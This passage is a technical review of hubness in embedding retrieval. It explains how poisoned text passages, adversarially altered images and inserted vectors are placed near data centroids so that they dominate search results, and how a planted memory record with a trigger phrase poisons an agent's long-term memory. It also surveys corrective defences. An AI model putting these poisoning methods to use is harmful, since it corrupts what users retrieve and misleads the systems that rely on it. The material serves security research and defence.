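Vector length can't explain the differences between the cosine retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif point instead to anisotropy, meaning a mean offset in the embeddings. In their main example, one passage on a topic reached 42.6% of queries on E5, which has a large offset, and 12.4% on MiniLM, which has almost none. Across the retrievers they compared, a single passage tended to succeed more often when the mean cosine was higher.

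They also measured the average cosine similarity between a sample of queries and unrelated hostile statements, which roughly indicates the offset between queries and passages. It was 0.69 for E5, 0.40 for GTR-T5, 0.17 for Arctic, 0.02 for MiniLM and 0.00 for all-MPNet. This order nearly matches that of the attack success rates, except that Arctic ranks third here but was the easiest of the five to attack.

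Arctic may be an exception because its queries and passages have different offsets. If the queries share a direction that genuine passages mostly lack, unrelated passages will have low cosines with the queries, and the retrieval thresholds will also be low. A vector in that shared direction could then exceed the thresholds for many queries, which would explain why the simulated attack reached 81% of queries on Arctic. Testing this would require measuring the mean cosine between Arctic's queries separately from the mean cosine between its passages.

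Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, found a similar trend in an attack on AI agents with long-term memory. Such an agent stores facts from its conversations and later retrieves them by embedding similarity. The attacker plants a false record that is meant to be retrieved only when a later query contains a particular phrase. Wang and colleagues composed the phrase against one embedding model and tested it on others. The phrase was more likely to retrieve the planted record on models with a higher mean cosine similarity across 5,000 random pairs of texts.

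Wang and colleagues suggest hubness as a possible reason, but their attack does not create a hub in the usual sense. The planted record and the query contain the same phrase, and the attack is designed to keep the record away from all other queries. The result shows that the trend holds for another kind of attack, but it adds little evidence about other models, because seven of the eight embedding models they used are among the nine that Ben-Tov and Sharif had tested.

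### The range of targeted queries

Queries on a single topic were much easier to attack than general queries, even on retrievers with almost no overall offset. On MiniLM, one passage reached 12.4% of the queries on a topic, while 100 passages reached only 0.9% of general queries.

The centroid formula explains this, since queries on one topic have a higher mean cosine with each other than queries on mixed topics do. Targeting a narrower set of queries therefore helps the attacker in the same way as a larger offset, and a retriever can be less safe on a particular topic than an average over all queries suggests.

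The passages also succeeded on many queries that did not closely resemble the attacker's samples. When Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated two tests on only the 30% of queries least similar to any sample, the success rate fell from 64% to 57% for queries about iPhones and from 72% to 59% for queries about mortgages.

In another test, they promoted an invented phone brand on the E5 retriever. They generated 150 questions that phone buyers might ask and gave the attacker half of them. They also added 200 passages promoting real brands to MS MARCO. Ten ordinary advertisements for the invented brand never reached the top 10. Ten optimised ones reached it for 76.2% of the remaining questions, about as often as the collection's roughly 115,000 passages mentioning Apple or the iPhone. Most real brands lost little. The iPhone's share of questions fell from 77.5% to 75.0%, and the Pixel's from 68.8% to 65.0%.

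Keeping a model's weights secret does not reliably protect it against narrow attacks. *TROPT* (2026), which presents a software framework for optimising text, used ten passages to attack queries about Harry Potter. Success rates were between 72% and 76% both on E5, with full access to the model, and on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, with access only through its public interface.

### Retrievers built on large language models

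Most of the retrievers above are built on small encoders such as BERT. Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked a newer retriever of this kind, GTE-ModernBERT, and two built on large language models, Qwen3-Embedding (0.6 billion parameters) and Stella (1.5 billion). The table adds these three to the five original cosine retrievers. The middle column shows the average cosine between queries and unrelated hostile statements, and the last shows the success rate of ten passages on a topic.

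| Retriever | Cosine with unrelated statements | Success rate at 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 70.4 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 45.0 |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 0.37 | 53.5 |
| Stella | 0.20 | 20.3 |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.13 | 43.0 |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 37.9 |
| All-MPNet | 0.00 | 26.5 |

Across the five original retrievers, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.70. Across all eight it falls to 0.52, and a correlation that weak across so few models could be due to chance. Stella and Arctic have similar cosines with unrelated statements, but the attack was nearly four times as successful on Arctic.

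The attack's low success rate on Stella may not reflect the model's geometry. Ben-Tov and Sharif had not adapted the attack to larger models and expect that doing so would make it more successful. They report no simulated attack on Stella, which would show how much the attack could improve.

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* compares more retrievers of this kind, but uses a version of the 2023 attack on general queries. With 50 passages, the attack's success rate at 20 on MS MARCO was 0.3% for the largest Qwen3 model (8 billion parameters) and 10.1% for ReasonEmbed, which is built on the same family. On HotpotQA, it was 11.0% for the largest Qwen3 model and 25.1% for the smallest. The rate for another retriever, Linq, ranged from 0.7% on MS MARCO to 43.8% on HotpotQA, so a retriever that resists the attack on one collection may not resist it on another.

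Attacks on one model, also from the GTE family but built on a large language model, had a success rate of 0.0% in every test. Contriever's rate was only 2.4% under the older method, so a rate of zero does not prove that a model is safe.

The same work compares mean cosine with poisoning success across seven retrievers, leaving out Contriever because of its long vectors. The correlation was 0.91 on MS MARCO (p < 0.01), but the paper lists no significant correlations with poisoning for Natural Questions or HotpotQA. It tested 36 correlations with robustness measures for mean cosine and IsoScore alone, so one or two would probably pass the 5% significance level by chance. The strong MS MARCO result supports the link with mean offset, but it may not apply to other collections.

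Uneven covariance predicted poisoning success less well than the mean offset did. The correlation between IsoScore and poisoning success was 0.65 on Natural Questions, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO, and none of these was significant. All three are positive, so if there is an effect, retrievers that spread their variance more evenly are somewhat easier to attack, and only the mean offset fits the claim that anisotropy makes a retriever vulnerable.

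### Is the offset a cause?

With so few models, many properties will correlate with vulnerability. Across the five original cosine retrievers, attack success has a rank correlation of 0.80 with retrieval quality on MS MARCO and 0.70 with cosine with unrelated statements. The first correlation does not show that good retrieval makes a system easy to poison. Even if offset and vulnerability had no connection, five models would produce a rank correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time.

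The retrievers also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. E5 has 12 layers, 109 million parameters and 768 coordinates, while MiniLM has 6 layers, 23 million parameters and 384 coordinates. Their training data and temperatures also differ. The two MPNet retrievers are a closer comparison because they have the same architecture and size. The simulated attack reached 18.5% of general queries on multi-QA MPNet and 1.1% on all-MPNet. But these two differ in training data, in how they combine token vectors, and in whether they use the dot product or cosine similarity.

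Arctic's developers built it by training E5 further, yet Arctic was easier to attack than E5 in every test with unseen queries. Further training can evidently make a retriever more vulnerable, though this comparison can't show which part of the training made Arctic more vulnerable.

A calculation shows why a high mean cosine can't be sufficient on its own. Take a cosine retriever with no offset and unit vectors. Shrink every vector to length √(1 − a²) and give it one extra coordinate with the value a. All vectors have length 1 again, and a cosine of s becomes

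a² + (1 − a²)s.

If a² is 0.7, the cosine of an unrelated pair rises from 0 to 0.70, and the cosine of a good match rises from 0.60 to 0.88. The order of the passages stays the same for every query, so retrieval quality does not change. The success of any inserted text does not change either, because the encoder gives that text the same extra coordinate as every other text.

The simulated attack, by contrast, becomes much stronger. A vector whose extra coordinate is 1 and whose other coordinates are all 0 has a cosine of 0.84 with every query. No text can have this embedding, because every text's extra coordinate is 0.84. An offset therefore helps a real attacker only if some texts lie farther along the shared direction than others. A high simulated success rate shows that a retriever would be vulnerable if an attacker could place vectors freely, but not that texts with the required embeddings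 exist.

The best test would change one retriever's offset and leave everything else the same. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* comes closest. It fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on MS MARCO with a penalty on high cosines between documents. On FiQA, the mean cosine dropped from 0.801 to 0.139, while nDCG@10, a standard measure of ranking quality, stayed at 35.5.

They then tested the new version on queries with misspellings, synonyms and other changes in wording, and found no consistent improvement. Yet across retrievers, the correlation on MS MARCO between mean cosine and the loss of quality from synonyms had been 0.97, higher than the 0.91 for poisoning. A strong correlation across retrievers therefore doesn't show that reducing one retriever's mean cosine will make it more robust to such changes.

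They report no poisoning attack on the new version, so the experiment does not show whether the offset affects inserted passages. The penalty was applied to document vectors, but hubs depend on the offset of the query vectors. Both offsets probably changed, since one encoder produces both kinds of vector, but a direct test would also have to measure the query offset.

For such a test, researchers would train several copies of one retriever with the same data and the same way of combining token vectors, varying the queries' offset while keeping retrieval quality equal. They would then run both the simulated and the actual attack on every copy. If only the simulated success rate rose with the offset, the added vulnerability would be limited to vectors that no text can produce. If both rates rose, the offset would be a cause of real vulnerability. None of the studies discussed here has reported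 this experiment, although the two versions of Qwen3-0.6B would be a natural starting point.

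## Images and vectors placed at the centre of the data (2022–2026)

Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated vectors at points in the embedding space that might not correspond to any text. Attackers have an easier task with sound or images, because they can adjust a recording or picture by tiny amounts until its embedding is close to the target. If a database accepts vectors directly, attackers don't need an input at all.

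### Songs moved towards an existing hub

Researchers made hubs on purpose in music recommendation before doing so in text retrieval. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2022) used 5,000 songs from FM4 Soundpark, a website where musicians upload their own work. Its recommender describes each song by a statistical model of its sound, much like the systems that Aucouturier and Pachet studied, and suggests the song's five nearest neighbours. A song counted as a hub if it appeared in at least 25 recommendation lists, five times the average. Before any attack, 202 songs were hubs and a third of the collection appeared in none of the lists, while the most recommended song appeared in 393.

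The attack, which Prinz, Flexer and Widmer introduced in 2021, slightly changes a song's audio to bring it closer to the nearest existing hub. It turned 2,206 songs (44.1%) into hubs, usually by adding noise that was faint but audible when compared with the original. The new hubs appeared in an average of 41.7 lists, about a tenth as many as the strongest natural hub. The attack could probably have put them in more lists, because it stopped as soon as a song reached 25.

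The method is still limited because it moves a song towards a position that a genuine song already occupies. The calculation for normally distributed data showed that the best position is the exact centre, which is usually empty.

### One image for 21,000 captions

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, attacked encoders that place images and text in the same embedding space, which lets people search for pictures by describing them. Their main test used 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, a standard image collection, and 25,000 captions as queries. They calculated the centroid of the embeddings of 100 random captions, then slightly altered an unrelated image to move its embedding as close as possible to that centroid.

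With ImageBind, an encoder for images, text, sound and other inputs, the altered image ranked first for 21,136 captions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102, and the average image for five. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack 100 times with different starting images. On average, the altered image ranked first for 85.1% of the captions and reached the top 10 for 99.0%. ImageBind ranks by cosine similarity, so a longer vector could not have improved the image's rank.

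The damage depends on how many results people look at. The correct image ranked first for 48.4% of captions before the attack and 10.9% after it. The share of captions with the correct image in the top 10 fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because a single inserted image takes up one place in each list.

A hundred captions may seem too few to represent 25,000, but the geometry explains why they are enough. Suppose random captions have a mean cosine of ρ, and the attacker samples n of them independently. The cosine between the centroid of the sample and the centroid of all captions is then about

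√[ρ ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)].

Random captions in ImageBind have a mean cosine of 0.219 with each other, so the average of 10 captions has a cosine of about 0.86 with the centre of all captions, and the average of 100 has a cosine of about 0.98. Zhang and colleagues found that samples larger than 100 brought only marginal gains. If the mean cosine between captions were 0.02, the average of 100 would reach only 0.82, so an attacker would need more queries to find the centre.

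Zhang and colleagues also tried targeting the embedding of the medoid, the most central caption in the sample, instead of the empty point between the captions. The success rate for first place fell from 85.1% to 11.8%. Nothing else differed between the two attacks, which supports the idea that the centre is a better target than any real item near it.

### Continuous inputs and the gap between images and text

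One reason an image helps the attacker is that its pixel values can change by very small amounts, and anyone with access to the encoder can calculate which changes bring the embedding closer to the target. Text can't be adjusted this gradually, because replacing a word makes the embedding jump and usually changes the meaning. When Zhang and colleagues halved the permitted change to each pixel, the altered image still ranked first for 62.8% of captions. With four times the permitted change, the rate was 91.5%.

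The attack depends heavily on access to the encoder. When the attacker could only submit images to the target model and see the results, the first-place rate was 0.7% to 5.0%, even after 100,000 attempts per image.

The other advantage comes from how these encoders arrange their embeddings. Images and captions share a space, but they occupy different parts of it, which researchers call the modality gap. Zhang and colleagues measured it in ImageBind:

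| Pair | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Two random captions | 0.219 |
| Two random images | 0.292 |
| A random image and a random caption | 0.014 |
| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The altered image and a caption | 0.392 |
| The centroid of the captions and a caption | 0.454 |

The captions and the images each have a mean offset, and the two offsets are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.06. A genuine image therefore gets almost nothing from the direction that the captions share, and its score with its own caption comes almost entirely from their specific content. The altered image has little specific content in common with most captions, but the shared direction alone gives it an average score of 0.392, which is higher than the 0.311 that a correct image gets.

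These figures also agree with the formula for the best average cosine, which gives √ρ = 0.47 for ρ = 0.219, close to the measured 0.454. The altered image had a cosine of about 0.86 with the centroid (0.392 / 0.454), which was close enough even though it fell short of the ideal point.

If the images had the same offset as the captions, every genuine image would score about 0.2 higher with every caption. A correct image would then score around 0.5 instead of 0.31, and the altered image, at 0.39, would usually lose. The previous section suggested that Arctic's queries might share a direction that its passages lack, which would keep the retrieval thresholds low. Measurements of ImageBind show this arrangement between captions and images.

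Searches within one modality should therefore be harder to attack, and they were when Zhang and colleagues used photographs of birds to search for other photographs of birds. With ImageBind, the altered image ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, although it reached the top 10 for 87.7%. The second figure is less alarming than it looks because the collection held just 200 images, so the top 10 covered a twentieth of it. The comparison with MS COCO also does not isolate the effect of the gap, because the bird collection was small and its subject narrow.

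Text-to-audio search gave intermediate results. In a collection of 816 clips, an altered clip ranked first for 52.2% of captions with ImageBind and 58.0% with AudioCLIP, a similar encoder.

### Hubs for other encoders and other queries

Text passages written to exploit one retriever almost never worked on another. Altered images sometimes did, but only between closely related encoders. For example, ImageBind took its image encoder from OpenCLIP-ViT. When OpenCLIP-ViT was among the models used to make the images, they ranked first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind, even though they were made without access to it. The rates were 0.1% and 0.2% on two encoders with different architectures.

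The same approach had some success on an image search application from Pinecone, a vector database company. The application's encoder is a private variant of CLIP, a widely copied image and text model, and Zhang and colleagues used only a public version. The altered image ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. Few organisations train their own image encoders, so attackers can often guess a model similar to the target.

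The rate also depends on which queries the attacker samples. Captions of video clips had a centroid close enough to that of the MS COCO captions to give a rate of 35.8%. Captions of sounds gave 10.6%, and descriptions of birds gave 4.8%.

A hub for a single subject was less sensitive to the source of the captions. Zhang and colleagues grouped the captions into 300 clusters and aimed an image at each cluster, using only captions from another collection. The images ranked first for 91.1% of the MS COCO captions in their clusters when made with video captions, and 96.7% when made with sound captions. The 100% that Zhang and colleagues report for images made with MS COCO captions is weaker evidence, because they appear to have tested those images on the same captions they aimed them at.

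### A theorem about the centre

A vector database stores embeddings together with the texts or images they represent. Some people publish collections with the embeddings already calculated, and others load these collections without checking them. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; not the team that reproduced the 2023 attack) considers an attacker who adds vectors to such a collection and attaches harmful text to them. The attacker doesn't need an input that produces the vector, because the vector doesn't have to be the embedding of the attached text, or of any text.

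They call their method the Black-Hole Attack because it uses the empty region around the centroid. In Contriever's embeddings of HotpotQA passages, they found almost no passages close to the centroid. After they divided the passages into 100 clusters, the area around each cluster's centroid was nearly empty too.

Li and colleagues then proved when a centroid is closer to a stored vector than every other stored vector is. They assume that the n vectors are independent draws from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and that the database ranks by Euclidean distance. The result depends on three quantities:

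- m₁ = tr(Σ), the total variance
- m₂ = tr(Σ²), the sum of the squared variances along the main directions
- λ, the variance in the direction that varies most

The effective dimension is m₁²/m₂, as defined earlier. The other summary they use is the effective rank, here m₁/λ, which is small when one direction dominates. (Rottach and colleagues used the same name for a different measure, based on entropy.) For a chosen failure probability δ, let t₁ = log(2/δ) and t₂ = log(2(n − 1)/δ). The condition is

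2(m₁ − 2√(m₂t₂)) > (1 − 1/n)(m₁ + 2√(m₂t₁) + 2λt₁).

**If the condition holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the centroid is closer to a given stored vector than any other stored vector is.**

The proof compares two distances:

1. Subtract the mean of the distribution from every vector. This changes no Euclidean distance, so the mean offset drops out.
2. The squared distance from the given vector to the centroid is usually about m₁. The right side of the condition is an upper limit that it exceeds with probability at most δ/2.
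3. The squared distance from the given vector to any other vector is usually about 2m₁, because both vectors vary. The left side is a lower limit for all n − 1 of these distances together, and it fails with probability at most δ/2.
4. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, the centroid is closer.

The underlying advantage is the same two-to-one ratio as in the earlier calculation for standard normal data. Adding more vectors makes it more likely that one will be unusually close, but this effect grows only with the logarithm of n.

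Li and colleagues summarise the condition as an effective dimension above roughly log(n/δ) and an effective rank above roughly log(1/δ). The exact condition is stricter. For a million vectors and δ = 0.05, it requires an effective dimension of more than 420 and an effective rank of more than 7, and neither is sufficient on its own. If the variance is the same in every direction, the data need about 440 dimensions to meet the condition. Direct calculation shows that the centre is already closer to a typical query than any of a million points at a little over 90 dimensions, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

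### How often the centroid wins in real data

Li and colleagues checked the condition using the covariance of real embeddings with 768 coordinates and a database of a million vectors. Their figures correspond to an effective dimension of about 590 and an effective rank of about 130. The left side of the condition is 1.830 and the right side is 1.697, so the condition holds. They give the failure probability as 0.1, but their values of t₁ and t₂ correspond to 0.05. By the theorem, the centroid would therefore win for at least 95% of the vectors. With the same covariance, the condition would hold for databases of up to about 170 million vectors.

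Real embeddings behaved differently. Li and colleagues encoded HotpotQA passages with three versions of BGE, a family of text encoders, and measured the share of stored vectors that were closer to the centroid than to any other stored vector. In small databases the share was as high as 99%. At 100,000 vectors it was between 39% and 66%, depending on the encoder, even though this database was only a tenth the size of the one in the numerical check.

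The likely reason is that passages are not independent draws from a normal distribution. The covariance describes how widely the vectors spread as a whole, but it reveals little about whether individual vectors have close neighbours. If every passage were stored twice, the covariance would stay the same, but every vector would have a neighbour at distance zero and the centroid would never be the nearest. Real collections contain milder versions of this, such as two passages from the same article. A larger sample of the collection includes more of these closely related passages, which would explain why the share falls faster than the theorem predicts.

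The share was much higher for smaller clusters. With about 100 vectors per cluster, centroids won more than 84% of the time under Euclidean distance and more than 74% under cosine similarity, at every database size. Results were almost the same for queries and stored passages. However, the attack used clusters of about 1,000 vectors each, so these percentages do not apply to it directly.

### Results of the vector attack

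Li and colleagues took 100,000 vectors from each of three collections, grouped them into 100 clusters, and added 1,000 vectors near the cluster centroids. They ranked vectors by cosine similarity. The table shows the percentage of queries with at least one inserted vector in the top 10 and, in brackets, the percentage of all top-10 places that inserted vectors took.

| Encoder | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
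|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.85 (93.66) | 94.85 (80.50) | 94.00 (83.15) |
| BGE | 99.45 (94.72) | 87.70 (71.41) | 92.25 (81.15) |
| GTE | 87.20 (72.52) | 77.05 (57.93) | 80.20 (64.54) |

When they instead put all 1,000 vectors near the centroid of the whole database, the inserted vectors took only about 30% of the places. Dividing the target by topic helped for the same reason as in the text attacks.

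Euclidean distance made the attack even stronger, raising its success rate on Contriever to between 99.6% and 100%. A centroid is shorter than the vectors it averages, which is an advantage under Euclidean distance but makes no difference under cosine similarity. Li and colleagues did not test the dot product, which Contriever normally uses and which penalises short vectors. An attacker would have to lengthen the centroids first, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did in their simulation.

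The vector attack also shows that Contriever's embeddings have central directions that attract most queries even under cosine similarity. In the 2023 experiment, the success of Zhong and colleagues' 50 passages fell to 0.0% when they switched Contriever to cosine similarity. This was because the passages had been composed to have long vectors and did not point in the central directions.

Faster, approximate search gave little protection. The attack succeeded about as often with most approximate indexes as with exact search. The largest exception was GTE on MS MARCO with HNSW, where the success rate fell from 77.05% to 52.50%. But even before the attack, that index found only 22.8% of the true nearest neighbours, while Li and colleagues had aimed for 90%.

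The attack also made answers worse. When Li and colleagues poisoned the database of LongRAG, which answers questions from retrieved passages, its F1 score (the overlap between its answers and the correct ones) fell from 49.7 to 24.6 on HotpotQA and from 20.9 to 3.2 on MuSiQue, whose questions also combine several facts. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model could still answer some HotpotQA questions from memory.

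### Do ten vectors simply fill ten places?

The number of inserted vectors is a reason to doubt the shares in brackets. With 1,000 vectors and 100 clusters, each cluster gets ten on average. These ten lie at almost the same point, so if one outscores the genuine passages for a query, the other nine usually do too, and together they fill the top 10.

This can be tested by comparing results for different numbers of inserted vectors. The table shows the percentage of top-10 places the inserted vectors took on Contriever.

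| Vectors inserted | Average per cluster | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 19.30 | 30.97 | 25.23 |
| 500 | 5 | 47.52 | 69.53 | 59.15 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 93.66 | 80.50 | 83.14 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 93.66 | 80.51 | 83.16 |

The share stops growing at ten vectors per cluster, as expected if each cluster's vectors fill the ten-result list. Li and colleagues describe 1% as the rate at which the attack saturates, but this rate follows from their choice of 100 clusters and ten results. With 200 clusters, filling the list from each cluster would take about 2,000 vectors in total.

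However, many queries must have been close to several centroids. Even with only one vector inserted per cluster, inserted vectors took between two and three of the top ten places on average. Longer lists show this more clearly. The ten vectors from one cluster could fill at most a third of a top-30 list and a fifth of a top-50 list. With 1,000 vectors inserted, inserted vectors took between 75% and 80% of the top 50, which requires the vectors of about four clusters. The share levels off because the number of places is limited, but the geometry lets several centroids outrank most genuine passages for the same query.

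Extra copies at the same point also do little to raise the success rate, because a query counts as a success if its list contains just one inserted vector. Inserting 100 vectors, one at each centroid, should reach nearly as many queries as inserting 1,000. Li and colleagues do not report success rates for fewer than 1,000 vectors. A success rate from their test with 100 would not settle the question, because their method rounds down and leaves any cluster of below-average size without a vector.

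### Why text passages did so much worse

These results seem to contradict those of Ben-Tov and Sharif. On most of their retrievers, one text passage reached none of the general queries, and even 100 passages reached fewer than 20% on every retriever except the two Contrievers. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Text passages | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine items | 8.8 million | 100,000 |
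| Inserted items | 1 to 100 | 1,000 |
| Inserted share | up to about 0.001% | 1% |
| Attacker's freedom | Must find a text, starting with a fixed statement | Can choose any vector |

Reaching the top 10 is much easier in a small collection. If Li and colleagues drew their MS MARCO passages at random from the 8.8 million, they kept about one in 88, so reaching the top 10 of their sample was about as hard as reaching the top 880 of the full collection. Such a difference in cutoff can matter a lot. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-topic results on all-MPNet, ten passages usually missed the top 10 but almost always reached the top 100.

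The freedom to choose vectors also matters, and Ben-Tov and Sharif's simulation separates its effect from that of collection size. In the full MS MARCO collection, 100 ideally placed vectors reached four to five times as many general queries on Arctic and E5 as real passages did. The vectors were at the centroids of queries rather than passages, but the comparison shows that having to find a text can remove most of an attack's success.

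The difference in numbers matters less than it appears to because most of the 1,000 vectors are copies. The fair comparison is between 100 centroids and 100 passages. The vector attack benefits from having 100 different targets instead of one. Ben-Tov and Sharif's simulation also predicts higher success with 1,000 passages, which would still be only about 0.01% of their collection.

Finally, Li and colleagues did not test the encoders MiniLM and all-MPNet, on which even 100 ideal vectors reached only about 1% of queries. Among the three encoders they did test, their success rates were lowest on GTE. Results from three encoders and small databases are not enough to support their claim that the weakness is independent of the encoder.

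Root (2026), in *Hub-based memory poisoning*, a master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, tested both vector and text insertion against an AI agent that stores past conversations and retrieves them by similarity. The attacker did not know what users would ask. In one stage, the attacker could insert vectors, which sets an upper limit on what the geometry allows. In the other, the attacker could insert only text and relied on stored conversations that were already close to the memory's hubs.

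Root concludes that such conversations displace relevant ones for many future queries and make the agent perform worse overall. Choosing real conversations avoids the difficulty of finding a text for a given vector, but it also means the method cannot use the empty centre of the data. In this respect it resembles the attack on songs, which moved songs towards existing hubs.

### Passages as a guide to queries

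The vector attack takes its targets from stored items, without using any queries. This works when queries and items occupy the same region but should fail when they do not. In ImageBind, a vector at the centre of the images would have an average cosine of about 0.03 with the captions, compared with 0.311 for a correct image. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by targeting the centroid of the captions.

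Li and colleagues ran one test with both images and text, using ScienceQA, a set of illustrated science questions. The success rate was 35.3%, less than half the lowest rate for text alone. A gap between image and text embeddings could explain the lower rate, but they did not measure that gap.

### Two claims about anisotropy

The theorem appears to conflict with the evidence from retrievers. Li and colleagues' condition fails if anisotropy is severe, which suggests that anisotropic embeddings are harder to attack, but Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers with more anisotropic embeddings tended to be easier to attack.

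The same word refers to different properties in the two claims. The theorem is about uneven covariance, since its condition contains only the variances of the data, while Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding is about a mean offset. Adding the same vector to every embedding shifts the mean without changing the covariance, and the first step of the proof removes any such shift.

The three artificial data sets from the section on anisotropy show how the properties combine. The theorem's condition here is for a million vectors and a failure probability of 0.05.

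| Unit vectors in 768 dimensions | Theorem's condition | Highest average cosine of one direction with all vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread, no offset | Met | 0 |
| Offset of 0.84, even spread around it | Met | 0.84 |
| No offset, half the variance in one direction | Not met | 0 |

In the first row, the centre is close to everything under Euclidean distance, but it has no direction, so an attacker cannot exploit it under cosine similarity. The second row has a large offset and an even covariance, which makes it anisotropic by Ben-Tov and Sharif's definition but nearly isotropic by the theorem's. It is the easiest of the three to attack under either measure. In the third row, only the covariance is uneven, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

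An uneven covariance does not always protect a collection, though. If the dominant direction in the third row separates two equal groups of texts, each group has its own offset of length about 0.71, and an attacker could aim one vector at each group. The theorem can't represent this case because it treats the data as a single normal distribution, and the case can't be seen from the average of 0 in the table.

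The correlations in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* are compatible with this distinction. The correlation between an even covariance and poisoning success was weak and not statistically significant, but it was positive, as the theorem would suggest.

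## Correcting, detecting and refusing hubs (2012–2026)

A retrieval system can correct its similarity scores so that hubs rank lower, scan its collection for items that appear too often in search results, or check each new item before it becomes searchable. The corrections came first, and researchers designed them for natural hubs.

### Mutual proximity

Centring removes only the advantage that items gain from being close to the overall average. Hara (2015), in *Localized Centering*, found that centring reduces the hubs caused by high dimension but not those that appear in very large collections. Other corrections use each item's neighbours.

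Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, started from an asymmetry. A hub is among the nearest neighbours of many items, but its own neighbour list has only k places, so most of those items are not among the hub's nearest neighbours. Their correction, mutual proximity, gives two items a high similarity only if each is close to the other compared with the rest of the collection. For items x and y among n items, it is

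MP(x, y) = (number of items that are farther from x than y is and also farther from y than x is) ÷ n.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 songs and a hub is the nearest neighbour of song x, but x is the hub's 400th nearest neighbour. At most 599 songs can be farther from both, so their mutual proximity is at most 0.60. If x and another song are each other's fifth nearest neighbours, at least 990 songs are farther from both, so their mutual proximity is at least 0.99 and that song now ranks above the hub among x's neighbours.

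Schnitzer and colleagues also tested local scaling, which divides the distance between two items by √(μₓμᵧ), where μₓ and μᵧ are the items' average distances to their own k nearest neighbours. Both methods greatly reduced hubness in high-dimensional data and improved classification. Schnitzer and colleagues cite an image search system where a similar correction cut the most frequent image's appearances in the top 10 from 1,062 to 54.

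Hoedt and colleagues used mutual proximity to defend the music recommender they had attacked. They report that it made the recommender much more robust against a range of attacks.

Calculating mutual proximity exactly is slow for large collections. According to Feldbauer and colleagues, it takes time proportional to the square of the number of items, although approximations take only linear time. For the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, the exact calculation would involve about 39 trillion pairs. Mutual proximity also compares items with each other, whereas a text retriever compares items with a separate set of queries.

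### CSLS

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) developed a correction for hubs when matching vectors between two separate sets. They placed the word vectors of two languages in one space and translated each word by finding its nearest neighbour in the other language. Hubs caused errors because a few words came out as the translation of many others.

Their correction is called cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS. With the source word as the query q and a possible translation as the item p, it is

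CSLS(q, p) = 2 cos(q, p) − r(q) − r(p).

Here r(q) is the query's average cosine with its K nearest items, and r(p) is the item's average cosine with its K nearest queries. Since r(q) is the same for every item, it does not affect the order of a query's results. An item that is close to many queries has a large r(p), so this term lowers the scores of hubs.

The earlier example of a shared mean had three passages and two queries, and passage B ranked first for both. With K = 2, r(p) is each passage's average over the two queries:

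| Passage | Cosine with query 1 | Cosine with query 2 | r(p) | 2 cos − r(p), query 1 | 2 cos − r(p), query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.51 | **0.59** | 0.43 |
| B | **0.57** | **0.57** | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.43 | **0.59** |

B drops to second place for both queries, behind the passage that best fits each query. Subtracting r(q), which is 0.56 for both queries, would lower every score equally.

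CSLS is closely related to centring. If K equals the number of queries and the vectors have length 1, r(p) equals q̄·p, where q̄ is the centroid of the queries. The score is then 2(q − q̄/2)·p, so the ranking is the same as if the system had subtracted half the centroid from each query. With a small K, the correction depends on the queries nearest each item, so it can also lower the score of an item that is a hub for only one cluster.

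Conneau and colleagues found that CSLS significantly improved word translation without parameter tuning. It was still in use in 2026, when *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, a comparison of embeddings for African languages, applied it with K = 10 and called that value standard practice.

### Can a correction create a weakness?

In *Reducing Hubness* (2015), Hara, Suzuki and colleagues linked hubness to security several years before the attacks on text retrievers. The subtitle, *A Cause of Vulnerability in Recommender Systems*, probably refers to hubness itself rather than to reducing it, which would make the paper an early argument for correcting hubness.

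Corrections can nevertheless favour new items if the system does not apply them to those items straight away. Suppose B in the table is a new passage and the system treats its r(p) as zero until the next update. B then scores 1.14 for both queries, compared with 0.59 for the best genuine passage, because the penalty lowers only the genuine passages' scores. Without any correction, B would have led by only 0.02.

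Zhang and colleagues describe a similar gap in querybank normalisation (QB-Norm), the correction proposed in the 2021 work on finding videos from text. If the system updates the correction only periodically, a new hub keeps its full score until the next update. They therefore tested a version that updates after every insertion, although they consider it too computationally demanding for large systems.

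### Corrections against adversarial hubs

QB-Norm keeps a bank of typical queries and records which items reach the top k for at least one of them. When such an item would rank first for a user's query, QB-Norm replaces its similarity s with

exp(βs) ÷ Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ),

where the sⱼ are the item's similarities with its K closest queries in the bank, and β sets the strength of the correction. The logarithm of this score is βs − log Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ). Like CSLS, QB-Norm therefore subtracts a term that grows with the item's popularity.

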